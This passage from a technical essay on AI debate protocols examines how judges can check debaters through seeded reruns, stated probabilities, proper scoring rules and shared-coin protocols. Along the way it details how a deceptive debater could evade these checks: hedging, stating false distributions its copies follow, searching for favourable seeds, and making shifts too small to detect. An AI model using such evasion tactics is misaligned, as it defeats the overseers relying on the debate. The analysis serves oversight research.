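A debater can pass these checks while lying. Its strategy is encoded in its weights, which are part of the agreed specification, so an exact rerun repeats the lie. Rinberg and colleagues note a similar limit to their own method, which protects against an attacker who tampers with the server but not against a model that gives away its weights as intended behavior.

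Fixed seeds can still help the judge test for strategy by keeping the noise constant while the context changes. The judge could give the same seed to a copy of the debater frozen before an attack and a copy frozen after it. If their one-word answers differ, the added text must have changed the scores, unless the top answers were nearly tied. The judge would also need many seeds and an irrelevant attack as a control to show that the answers follow the debater's interest.

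A shared seed does not guarantee that a debater will give the same answer to paraphrases. Suppose that rewording the iceberg question raises the score of "ice" from 2 to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Seed A adds the same noise as before, but "ice" now totals 3.37 and beats "both" at 3.25, so the answer changes.

For one-word answers, a shared seed makes disagreement less likely. If the model gives one of two possible answers 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under another, independent draws disagree 26% of the time, while draws with the same Gumbel noise disagree 10% of the time. This advantage shrinks in longer answers because, once the texts differ, the sampler adds the same noise to different sets of scores.

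A single repeatable answer also doesn't show how strongly the model favored it. At temperature zero, a model that gives "ice" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer "ice" every time. Running each model with ten different seeds at temperature 1 would usually distinguish them. The 99% model gives ten identical answers about 90% of the time, but the 51% model does so only 0.2% of the time. The judge can record all ten seeds to make the whole experiment repeatable.

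Temperature zero can also exaggerate a small change. Suppose a paraphrase lowers the probability of "ice" from 51% to 49% and raises the probability of "both" from 49% to 51%. At a temperature of 1, two copies given different wordings would disagree about half the time, as would two copies given the same wording. At temperature zero, the copies given different wordings would disagree every time, and a questioner could present this as a reliable contradiction even though the probabilities had shifted by only two percentage points.

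If two copies of a debater get the same seed, question and context, their answers will match apart from numerical noise whether the debater is honest or lying. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of honesty. When the questions differ, a shared seed might also help a liar's copies coordinate. The judge should normally use separate seeds to test consistency and repeat a seed only to check where an answer came from.

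### Choosing the seed

Neither debater should choose the seeds alone. If a debater has a 20% chance of giving an answer that helps it, someone on its side who could run the model would find a seed that produces that answer after about five tries. A questioner could search in the same way for seeds that make an honest debater slip. In both cases, a later rerun would reproduce the answer exactly, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had searched for the seed.

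The judge should choose the seed only after freezing the model copy and accepting the final wording of the question. A questioner who knows the seed beforehand and has access to the model can try different wordings in private. If each wording behaves like a fresh draw with a 5% chance of a slip, 60 attempts will produce at least one slip about 95% of the time. The judge should also fix the number of draws before choosing the seed, so that nobody can ask for another seed after seeing an answer.

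The judge could draw the seeds or, if the debaters do not trust the judge, have both sides contribute to the draw. One random number is enough for many questions, because a program can combine it with each question's number to produce separate seeds. The judge must keep the random number secret until the last question is final.

Rinberg and colleagues assume a secure log that records every input, output and seed and allows no later changes. The choice of answers to check must also be unpredictable, or an operator could cheat only on the others. If the judge checks a random 10% and the operator has replaced 20 answers, the check misses all 20 about 12% of the time. It misses a single replaced answer 90% of the time. Since one answer can decide a debate, the judge should check every answer shown. Each check requires only one pass through the model.

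### What commercial services allow

An outsider using a closed commercial model cannot run most of these checks. DiFR requires the model's weights, which are available only to the developer and anyone it trusts with them. Services have also been withdrawing the settings that made even approximate reruns possible.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its programming interfaces, lists the seed setting as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. The setting never guaranteed identical output, only a "best effort" to produce it. OpenAI has also deprecated a fingerprint that helped users notice changes to its servers. It recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a user who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on its forum could not find a seed setting in Responses.

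Developers can no longer rely on setting the temperature either. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must leave out temperature and requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two models accept neither.

According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature. By default, it also omits the text of its reasoning from the response, though developers can request a summary. Without the reasoning tokens, even someone with the weights could not replay an answer from that response alone.

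Google's latest general-purpose Gemini models no longer support temperature, according to *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, the Japanese version of the company's guide to model settings. Vincent Schmalbach's blog reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting without returning an error. Google Cloud still lists a seed setting in one of its references, but calls the output only "mostly deterministic".

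Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. An outsider can request answers at temperature zero, which need no seed, and compare each token with the top choice from their own copy of the model. However, a dishonest provider could run the agreed model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To check answers at other temperatures, the outsider needs a provider that accepts seeds and discloses its sampling rule.

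## Asking for a distribution instead of a single answer

An exact rerun can confirm that a debater gave a certain answer, but it doesn't show how close the debater came to giving another. The judge can ask about that directly. Suppose the questioner asks a copy of the debater how probable each meaning of "the iceberg" is, and it replies "70% only the ice, 30% the ice and the air". A debater that is honestly unsure can say so this way in one reply. Two copies that each had to pick one meaning with those probabilities would contradict each other 42% of the time, but two copies that both reply "70/30" agree.

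### Two meanings of "70%"

A debater's answer of "70% A" may mean that A is 70% likely to be true, or that 70% of its copies would answer A. An honest debater can give different numbers for the two. If it gives A a 70% chance of being true, every copy may answer A because A is its best guess. A judge who took the 70% as a forecast of the copies' answers would expect 20 A's out of 20 less than once in a thousand tries (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008), and might wrongly accuse the debater of misreporting. The questioner can avoid this confusion by asking either "How likely is A to be true?" or "Out of 100 copies of you, how many would answer A?"

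The judge can compare the stated percentages with three things:

- **The truth.** A debater is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true.
- **The debater's own sampled answers.** This tests self-prediction, the ability to forecast what the copies will answer.
- **Its other stated probabilities.** These are coherent if they fit together, so a debater that gives A 70% should give "not A" 30%.

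A debater can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a model that repeats the same mistake every time can predict its own answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. The question also limits which checks are possible. Nobody can look up what the debater meant by "the iceberg", so the judge can test only self-prediction and coherence. There is a true answer to whether the tub overflows, but the judge doesn't know it, which is why they are relying on the debate.

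The percentages a model states often describe something other than its own answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that models asked to name a US state kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with probabilities, its percentages came close to how often each name appears in a large collection of training text. Those percentages would poorly predict the model's own answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that how often an answer occurs also differs from the probability that a claim is true.

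*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that three open models stated for each option in the World Values Survey with the probabilities they gave those options when answering. The models answered as a typical person from a particular country. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. The stated percentages were also much more evenly spread than the probabilities. Part of the gap may come from the task, since the percentages described a whole population and the answer came from one imagined person. A judge who words the question loosely could mistake such a gap for dishonesty.

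### Comparing a forecast with the copies' answers

Suppose a debater forecasts that 70% of its copies will answer A. The judge puts the question to 20 copies that have not seen the forecast, and only 6 answer A. If each copy really had a 70% chance of answering A, the probability of getting 6 or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{20}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{20-k}\approx 0.0003$$

The forecast is almost certainly wrong. Whether it was a lie depends on how well an honest model can make such forecasts.

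Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the forecast is right, the number of A's will be between 10 and 18 about 97.5% of the time, so the judge might accept any count in that range. But if the copies answer A half the time, the count will fall outside the range only 41% of the time. The judge would need about 170 copies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from the forecast of 70%.

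### Scoring percentages against the truth

When the truth becomes known, a scoring rule can give the debater a reason to report its real belief. The Brier score is a common choice. If the debater gives A a probability of *q*, its loss is $(1-q)^2$ if A is true and $q^2$ if A is false. For a debater that believes A is 70% likely, the expected loss is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2$$

The loss is smallest when the debater reports 70%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call a scoring rule "proper" if reporting the true probability always minimizes the expected loss. The logarithmic score, whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is also proper. Using the distance between the report and the outcome as the loss is simpler but not proper. The table gives the expected losses for the same debater.

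| Reported probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the distance rule, the debater does best by claiming certainty.

Calibration alone is a weaker test than a proper score. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a debater that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier loss is 0.25 on every question. A debater that is 95% sure of each answer and right 95% of the time has an average loss of about 0.05.

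Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding it for correct answers and subtracting the Brier loss on its stated confidence. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions like those in training, the error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 against 0.46, so about half of the overconfidence remained.

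Without the reward for correctness, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence in it, and have no Brier loss. With the combined reward, a model that accurately states the probability *p* that its answer is right earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

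Prompting can also improve calibration. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to spread their probability over all the possible answers instead of rating a single one. GPT-4.1's calibration error fell from 0.263 to 0.136 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.277 to 0.100 on open ones. For open questions, the prompt included "None of the above", and removing that option made the results worse. A cross-examiner should let the debater assign probability to "none of these" and to "the question is ambiguous". But *Hearsay or Fact?* notes that the method made a small Qwen model's calibration worse on a test of olympiad problems.

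### Checking whether the percentages fit together

The judge can test coherence without knowing the truth. Suppose one copy of the debater gives a 70% chance that "the iceberg" means only the ice, and another gives a 40% chance that it does not. A debater that accepted both probabilities would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Someone could sell it both tickets for $1.10 and pay out only $1 either way.

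*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this guaranteed profit into a measure of incoherence. It imagines a market maker whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and move as a trader buys and sells. If the forecaster gives a claim probability *a* and its negation probability *b*, the largest profit that the trader can guarantee is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

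The profit is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%, and a pair fails the check if its profit exceeds 0.01. A pair of 70% and 40% gives about 0.011 and just fails, while 70% and 35% gives 0.003 and passes. But 99% and 6%, which also add up to 105%, give 0.022 and fail because the measure is more sensitive near 0% or 100%.

Asking separate copies about separate options should expose a debater that inflates whichever option the questioner mentions, because its percentages would add up to more than 100%. But honest models make similar mistakes. Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in answers that could not all be right, and even after calibration training the totals exceeded 100% on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The judge therefore needs to know how often honest copies of the model fail this check. Passing it is weak evidence of honesty, because a coherent set of percentages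 can be entirely made up.

### Whether models know their own answer distributions

Most of the evidence suggests that models predict their own answers poorly unless trained to. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could summarize the range of answers they would give to factual questions. A separate model saw a new answer with one word hidden and guessed the word twice, once after reading 50 sampled answers and once after reading only the summary. A good summary should lead to the same guesses. The table gives the average difference between the guesses, in thousandths, for four of the models (lower is better).

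| Model | Its single top answer | Summary of all possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

For these models, asking for all the possibilities was no better than taking one answer, and asking the model to reason about them first made things worse. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summary included several answers even though its samples all gave the same one. Models trained to reason did no better. Drawing ten answers and having the model summarize them did work, but a judge who has ten answers can count them without the model's summary.

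Models may know more about AI systems in general than about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with measured rates. Across nine tests, the average correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no more accurate about themselves than smaller models. The errors also tended to flatter the models, whose predictions of their own harmful behavior were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for a generic agent. A debater asked how often its copies would change their story may therefore give too low a number without intending to mislead.

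Results are better for some short choices. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (*Me, Myself, and π*, 2026) gave models two-option ethical dilemmas and estimated how often each model chose each option after reasoning. They then asked the models to predict, without reasoning, what they would choose after reasoning. GPT 5.2's predictions matched those choices much more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did, so it could partly anticipate the outcome of its reasoning. Across the study's four tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models could.

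Training can improve self-prediction too, at least for very short answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the reply's second character would be. They compared predicted and actual distributions using 20 samples for each prompt. On one task, the average error of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 23.0 points to 8.7. A different model trained on the same Llama model's behavior reached only 21.3. But the trained models could not predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to cross-examination.

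Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these don't establish that models monitor their own internal states. A model might instead simulate the answer it would give and report the result. A judge doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the self-prediction check depends only on whether the forecasts are accurate.

Errors of this size would make the check unfair to honest debaters. Suppose a debater predicts that 70% of its copies will answer A, but overestimates by 23 points, like the untrained Llama model, so only 47% do. With 20 copies and an accepted range of 10 to 18 A answers, it would fail about half the time. If it overestimated by 8.7 points, it would fail about 10% of the time. Before treating a failed forecast as evidence of lying, the judge should measure how often the same model fails when it is honest.

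The confidence models express in ordinary language also often fails to match how consistently they answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines a model's internal confidence in a statement as the share of its repeated answers that do not contradict it. If 3 answers in 10 contradict a statement, the internal confidence is 0.7, and a model that asserts the statement without hedging overstates it by 0.3. Leading models score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 means expressed and internal confidence match perfectly. A model that always expressed the same confidence would score 0.5, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that reasoning training alone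 did not improve the match.

A model can be trained to state the rate at which its own samples agree, but this can fail if the samples rarely disagree. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a small Gemma model got 48% of 2,000 training questions right in all ten attempts and 36% wrong in all ten. Nearly all the resulting training examples had high confidence, so the model could do well by saying 95% every time. Training for self-prediction needs enough questions on which the model's answers vary.

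### Hedging every answer at 50%

A dishonest debater could avoid commitment by answering "50% A, 50% B" to every question. A proper scoring rule penalizes this, but only if someone learns the correct answer. For example, if the debater is 95% sure of the answer, hedging raises its expected Brier loss from about 0.05 to 0.25.

Supervisors can mix in questions whose answers they already know. If one question in ten has a known answer, and the debater can't tell which, the average penalty for hedging is 0.02 per question. Multiplying the penalty on the known questions by ten would bring the average back to 0.2. The known questions must look like the others, or the debater can answer the known ones honestly and hedge on the rest.

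Another defense is to compare the debater's forecast with its copies' answers. Suppose a debater forecasts an even split, but 19 of its 20 copies answer A. If the forecast were right, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about once in 25,000 tries. To pass the check, the debater has to make its copies actually disagree.

Hedging may not help the debater's argument either. The iceberg argument fails under both meanings, so it doesn't matter how the debater divides its probability between them. The honest side can accept the 50/50 split and show the judge the mistake in each case. A hedge protects the debater only if its argument works under at least one of the meanings it lists.

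### Stating a false distribution and following it

A more careful liar could report false percentages and have its copies answer at those rates. Suppose the debater assigns A a probability of only 10% but reports 70%, and 70% of its copies answer A. It passes the self-prediction check because its forecast matches the copies' answers, and it passes the coherence check because its percentages add up to 100%. The lie can be exposed only by comparing its percentages with the truth.

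Suppose a debater believes A is 10% likely but reports 70%. If A turns out to be false, its Brier loss is 0.49, compared with 0.01 if it had been honest. One false claim is weak evidence of lying, because 30% of the claims that an honest debater rates at 70% are also false. The likelihood ratio in favor of lying is 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the debater does this on ten separate questions and A is false on nine of them, the ratio rises to about 2,800 (3⁹ × 0.1/0.7). The judge would therefore need a record of settled questions. Even a good record wouldn't necessarily show that the debater knows the subject, because a forecaster can pass some calibration tests without knowing anything about it.

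Honest errors can look the same from inside the debate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions and found that it was confidently wrong in 28% of cases for everyone who ran the test. Such a model could correctly predict its own answers even when those answers were wrong. Some of its agreement also depended on the order of the options. When the order changed, its most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so the judge should shuffle the options before relying on a stated distribution.

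Current models would struggle to match their answers to made-up percentages when told to. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers told models to answer "1" with a given probability. Each model rarely answered "1" when the requested probability was below some threshold and nearly always did when it was above. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests when each sample came from a separate request. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models were better at recognizing which biased coin had produced a set of results than at imitating the coin.

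This difficulty is only a partial defense. A debater could look for false percentages that match its existing tendencies, or learn in training to produce the right mixture of answers. The difficulty also hurts honest debaters if the rules require their copies to draw answers in proportion to their beliefs. Some debate protocols avoid this by using a shared random number, instead of the model, to pick an answer from the stated probabilities.

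When the judge doesn't know the truth, it can still compare the percentages that copies of the debater give with and without a stake in the answer. If the probability given to answer A rises from 10% to 70% only when A helps the debater, the stated belief probably depends on the debater's interest. Asad and colleagues found that models often rate their own lies as unlikely, which gives some reason to expect such gaps in current models. This comparison would not catch a debater that states the same false percentages everywhere.

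Supervisors could also pay experts to settle a random sample of disputed questions after the debate. If they check one question in 20, they can multiply the penalty by 20 to keep the expected penalty for a false distribution the same. That may work for questions that are expensive to answer, but not for questions that experts cannot settle.

### What log probabilities add

Some systems report the probability that the model gave to each token it could have written. They usually give the logarithm, so −0.36 means about 70%. For a one-word answer, the judge can read the distribution from a single run instead of drawing 20 copies. The debater also can't state one distribution while following another, because the program draws the answer using these probabilities.

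The advantage largely disappears when a model reasons before answering. Suppose seven copies out of ten reason their way to "only the ice" and three to "the ice and the air", and each then has a 99% chance of writing down its conclusion. The log probabilities show 99% for the chosen answer in every copy, although the copies split 70/30. To recover the split, the judge would have to average over many runs, which is hardly better than counting the answers. Damani and colleagues found similar inflation in a model trained only for correct answers. When they used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence, the calibration error was 0.36, almost as bad as the 0.37 for its stated confidence.

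For longer answers, the judge also has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning. The total still only measures how likely the model is to write an answer with that meaning. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability of a response should not be used as the probability of the event it describes. For example, a debater that has learned to repeat a lie will assign it a high log probability.

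Anyone who runs a model from its weights can compute these numbers, but outsiders can get them only if the provider offers them. Liu and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They aren't available for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so outsiders have to rely on stated percentages and repeated answers for those two models.

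## Committing to a probability and drawing the answer with a shared coin

When a debater draws its own answer, the judge can't be sure whether a convenient answer came up by chance. The rules can remove this doubt by making the debater state a probability and then using a random number that neither side controls to draw the answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol that works this way. It is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing, and the judge needs far less.

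### One round of the protocol

The debate concerns the result of a long procedure, such as a research plan in plain English, that calls for human judgement at some steps. The model treats human judgement as random, so the same question can get different answers. Debater A claims that the procedure comes out "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and debater B disputes this. They go through the procedure one yes-or-no step at a time:

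1. A states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the earlier steps.
2. Each side asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The two numbers are added modulo 1, which means dropping the whole part of the sum.
4. If the result is no greater than A's stated probability, the answer to the step is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
5. B lets the debate continue or stops it.

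If B stops the debate, the judge collects fresh human answers to that one step. A wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to the stated probability; otherwise B wins. If B never stops the debate, the answer to the last step decides the winner.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan leaves out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A excludes one study and gives a probability of 0.75 that a person would call it flawed. Suppose the random numbers are 0.30 and 0.85. Their sum is 1.15, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.15. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed in the debate. If the numbers were 0.30 and 0.60, the sum would be 0.90, which is above 0.75, and the study would stay in the review.

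Two honest copies can agree on the 75%, even though single answers drawn at that rate would often conflict.

### Why one honest number is enough

Suppose A is dishonest and its copy always gives 0.30, while B's copy honestly picks a number at random. The study counts as flawed if B's number is at most 0.45, or if it is at least 0.70, where the sum reaches 1 and wraps around to 0. The two ranges have lengths 0.45 and 0.30, so the probability is 0.75. If A's copy gives 0.90 instead, B's number has to fall between 0.10 and 0.85, and the probability is still 0.75.

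Adding a fixed number, modulo 1, to the honest side's uniformly random number leaves every result equally likely, just as turning a wheel of fortune before a fair spin leaves every position equally likely. The same holds if the dishonest side picks its number at random, provided it does not know the honest number.

An honest debater can therefore be sure that each answer was drawn with exactly the probability A stated. The judge can be sure too, assuming, as the 2020 rules do, that at least one debater is honest. An unlikely answer is then bad luck, and the debaters can dispute only the probability A committed to before the draw. B also gains nothing by waiting for an unwelcome draw and then objecting, because the objection only triggers a check of A's probability, which A passes at least 98% of the time if the probability is accurate.

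The argument fails if the honest number isn't uniform, and language models are poor at producing random numbers on request. Suppose an honest copy only gives numbers between 0.3 and 0.8. An opponent that has noticed this can always answer 0.70. The sum then falls between 0 and 0.5, and the study always counts as flawed. A debater should therefore take its number from a random number generator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. That version uses outside randomness instead of the two numbers, so it does not cover the coin-flipping argument. In the code posted in Irving (2023), *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, B also has to accept or reject the probability before the draw. The constants differ from the paper's, and the Lean version is the one to trust if in doubt. According to the project's description,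 *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean code proves that the protocol is correct, but the only resource it counts is queries to human judgement.

### How small errors add up

The judge can check a probability only to within some tolerance, and a dishonest debater can exploit this over many steps. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 human judgements are all favorable, and each is favorable with probability 99.85%. The conclusion then holds about 22% of the time (0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰). If the debater rounds every probability up to 100%, the conclusion becomes certain. The debater overstates each probability by only 0.15 percentage points, so a judge with a tolerance of 0.17 points would accept them all.

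The protocol therefore requires a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to such errors. A procedure is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human judgement by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of the final answer by no more than *K* times as much:

$$\left|P(\text{yes})-P'(\text{yes})\right|\le K\varepsilon$$

In the example, changing each judgement by 0.15 points moves the result by 78 points, so *K* must be at least 518. The protocol can still handle such a procedure, but only with a much smaller tolerance and far more human answers. It sets $d=150K$ and uses a tolerance of $1/(4d)$ and a sample of $192\,d^2\ln 100$ answers for the check. The table applies these formulas to three ways of using 99 judgements.

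| Procedure | *K* | *d* | Tolerance | Human answers per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one judgement at random and report it | 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| Report the majority | 8 | 1,200 | 1/4,800 | 1.3 billion |
| Report "yes" only if all 99 are favorable | 99 | 14,850 | 1/59,400 | 195 billion |

### What one check costs

Even with *K* = 1, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one objection. In the caffeine example, A's 75% passes only if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of raters call the study flawed. If 76% do, A loses, even though that is a stronger reason to exclude the study. With 100 raters and the same tolerance, an accurate A would pass only if exactly 75 of them saw a flaw, which happens about 9% of the time.

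With twenty million answers, the judge's sample has at least a 98% chance of being accurate to within 1/1,200. An honest A's estimate is also accurate to within 1/1,200, so if the sample is that accurate, the two figures differ by less than 1/600. If A is off by 1/400 or more, an equally accurate sample will differ from A's figure by at least 1/600, and A will lose.

These constants are larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same assurance with about 3.3 million answers. That is still impractical, but the theorem is mainly about how the required work grows. For a fixed *K*, the number of answers does not depend on the length of the procedure, and the judge makes at most one check per debate.

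Most of the human answers are needed because human judgement is random. If every question had one fixed answer, A could write out the whole procedure, B could point to one mistake, and the judge would need at most one human answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds a similarly low figure for how much of the transcript a judge must read. For any problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of queries to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

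### Winning three debates in five

The theorem guarantees that an honest debater wins more often than not. Completeness of 3/5 means that if A's claim is true and A is honest, A wins at least 60% of the time, whatever B does. Soundness of 2/5 means that if the correct answer is "no" and B is honest, A wins at most 40% of the time, whatever A does.

Most of the shortfall from 100% comes from the procedure itself, which may give the right answer only two-thirds of the time. Small errors in the stated probabilities can take away another 1/150. Two further allowances of 1/50 cover the chance that A's estimates are badly off and the chance that the judge's sample misleads. For an honest A, this gives

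$$\left(\frac23-\frac1{150}\right)\left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^2\approx0.634$$

which is above 3/5. A similar sum for a dishonest A comes to exactly 2/5.

A single loss is therefore weak evidence against a debater. If A loses 60% of debates when its claim is wrong and 40% when it is right, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a loss raises the probability that the claim is wrong from 50% to only 60%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result gives stronger evidence. The side with the right answer wins a majority of 11 debates at least 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time. With *K* = 1, those 101 debates could require 2 billion human answers if B objected in every one.

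### Which kinds of noise the proof covers

The proof allows for randomness in human judgement and in the procedure, but it assumes that an honest debater can predict human judgement very accurately. During training, only the judge would consult real people, while the debaters would predict what people would say. At each step, an honest debater samples its prediction many times and reports the average. For a procedure with 1,000 steps and *K* = 1, the formula requires about 50 million samples per step.

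Averaging removes the debater's sampling noise but not its mistakes. Suppose an honest A believes that 72% of people would call the caffeine study flawed, when the true figure is 75%. Its error is 18 times the tolerance, so it will almost certainly lose if B objects, and more sampling would only make it more confident in 72%. An honest B can also lose by objecting to an accurate probability. Current models are probably not accurate enough to avoid these errors. Even after training, the Llama model tested by Binder and colleagues was off by 8.7 points when it predicted its own short answers, which should be easier than predicting people's judgements.

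A failed check therefore shows that the stated probability was wrong, but not that the debater lied. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol can work with debaters that only approximately predict human judgement, and what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

A debater can also misstate its probabilities by too little to fail the check. Holland and colleagues show that if A shifts every probability by less than $1/(16d)$, or 1/2,400 when *K* = 1, its chance of winning barely changes. They worry that A could use these shifts to influence what the judge learns about a separate matter. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, A could favor evidence that suggests neglected maintenance.

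One proposal is to let B object to the average error over the last *N* steps, with a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. A window of 256 steps would catch a steady shift of 1/2,400. An unbiased A would still win at least 60% of the time, while an A with that shift would win less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to check every step in the window, and errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

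### Letting the other side assign the probabilities

The shared-coin protocol requires A to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Other forms of debate avoid this by having A split a claim into subclaims and letting B choose one to examine. But in those debates A can hide a mistake where neither side can find it. For example, A could argue that a large number is prime by splitting the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. A quick test can show B that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible, so B can't tell which range to challenge.

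Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, gives B a task it can manage. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), A, the "prover", splits the claim into subclaims, and B, the "estimator", estimates the probability that each is true. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and later chooses which subclaim to examine next. The protocol then uses a trusted source of randomness to draw truth values for the subclaims from B's probabilities, and checks whether the original claim would hold given those values.

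A earns a reward if B's new probabilities differ from its old one in the direction A named. Suppose B first gives a claim 70%, and A says that this is too low. A splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true, and B gives each a 95% chance, independently of the other. This implies 90.25% for the original claim, so A gains 0.2025 on average, before scaling, and B loses the same amount. In the last round, a human answer replaces B's probabilities. Rewards grow each round, so an honest A can recover its earlier losses when B is finally caught.

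B can protect itself from a hidden mistake by admitting that it doesn't know where the mistake is. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, B gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim A chooses is then probably true, in which case B's probability is off by only 0.1 and A earns little.

The guarantee mainly assumes that an honest A knows the right answer to every subclaim and that its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies favor a drug and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong up to 100% of the time. That is four times the error rate of the favorable studies, so the stability parameter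 $\rho$ is 4. If the conclusion depended on ten subclaims all being true, $\rho$ would be 10. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

An honest A can lose if it has no stable argument, even when its answer is right. A dishonest A doesn't benefit from an unstable argument, because an honest B can still win on average if it uses somewhat more compute than A. But this guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Because B's best strategy depends on A's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating B several times in training for each update to A.

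This protocol handles uncertainty better than noise. The proof assumes that B's probabilities come from a fixed function and that every question to a human has one fixed answer. A real model might usually give 70% but sometimes give 80%. If A can predict B's usual answer, it can claim that 80% is too high and gain when B's later probabilities imply 70% again. B can reduce this loss by averaging several estimates before committing to a probability.

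### Tests and new protocols in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in what they describe as the first full implementation of prover-estimator debate. Small Llama models played both roles in debates about long reading passages, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator with the Brier score after every batch of debates and updated the prover after every fifth batch.

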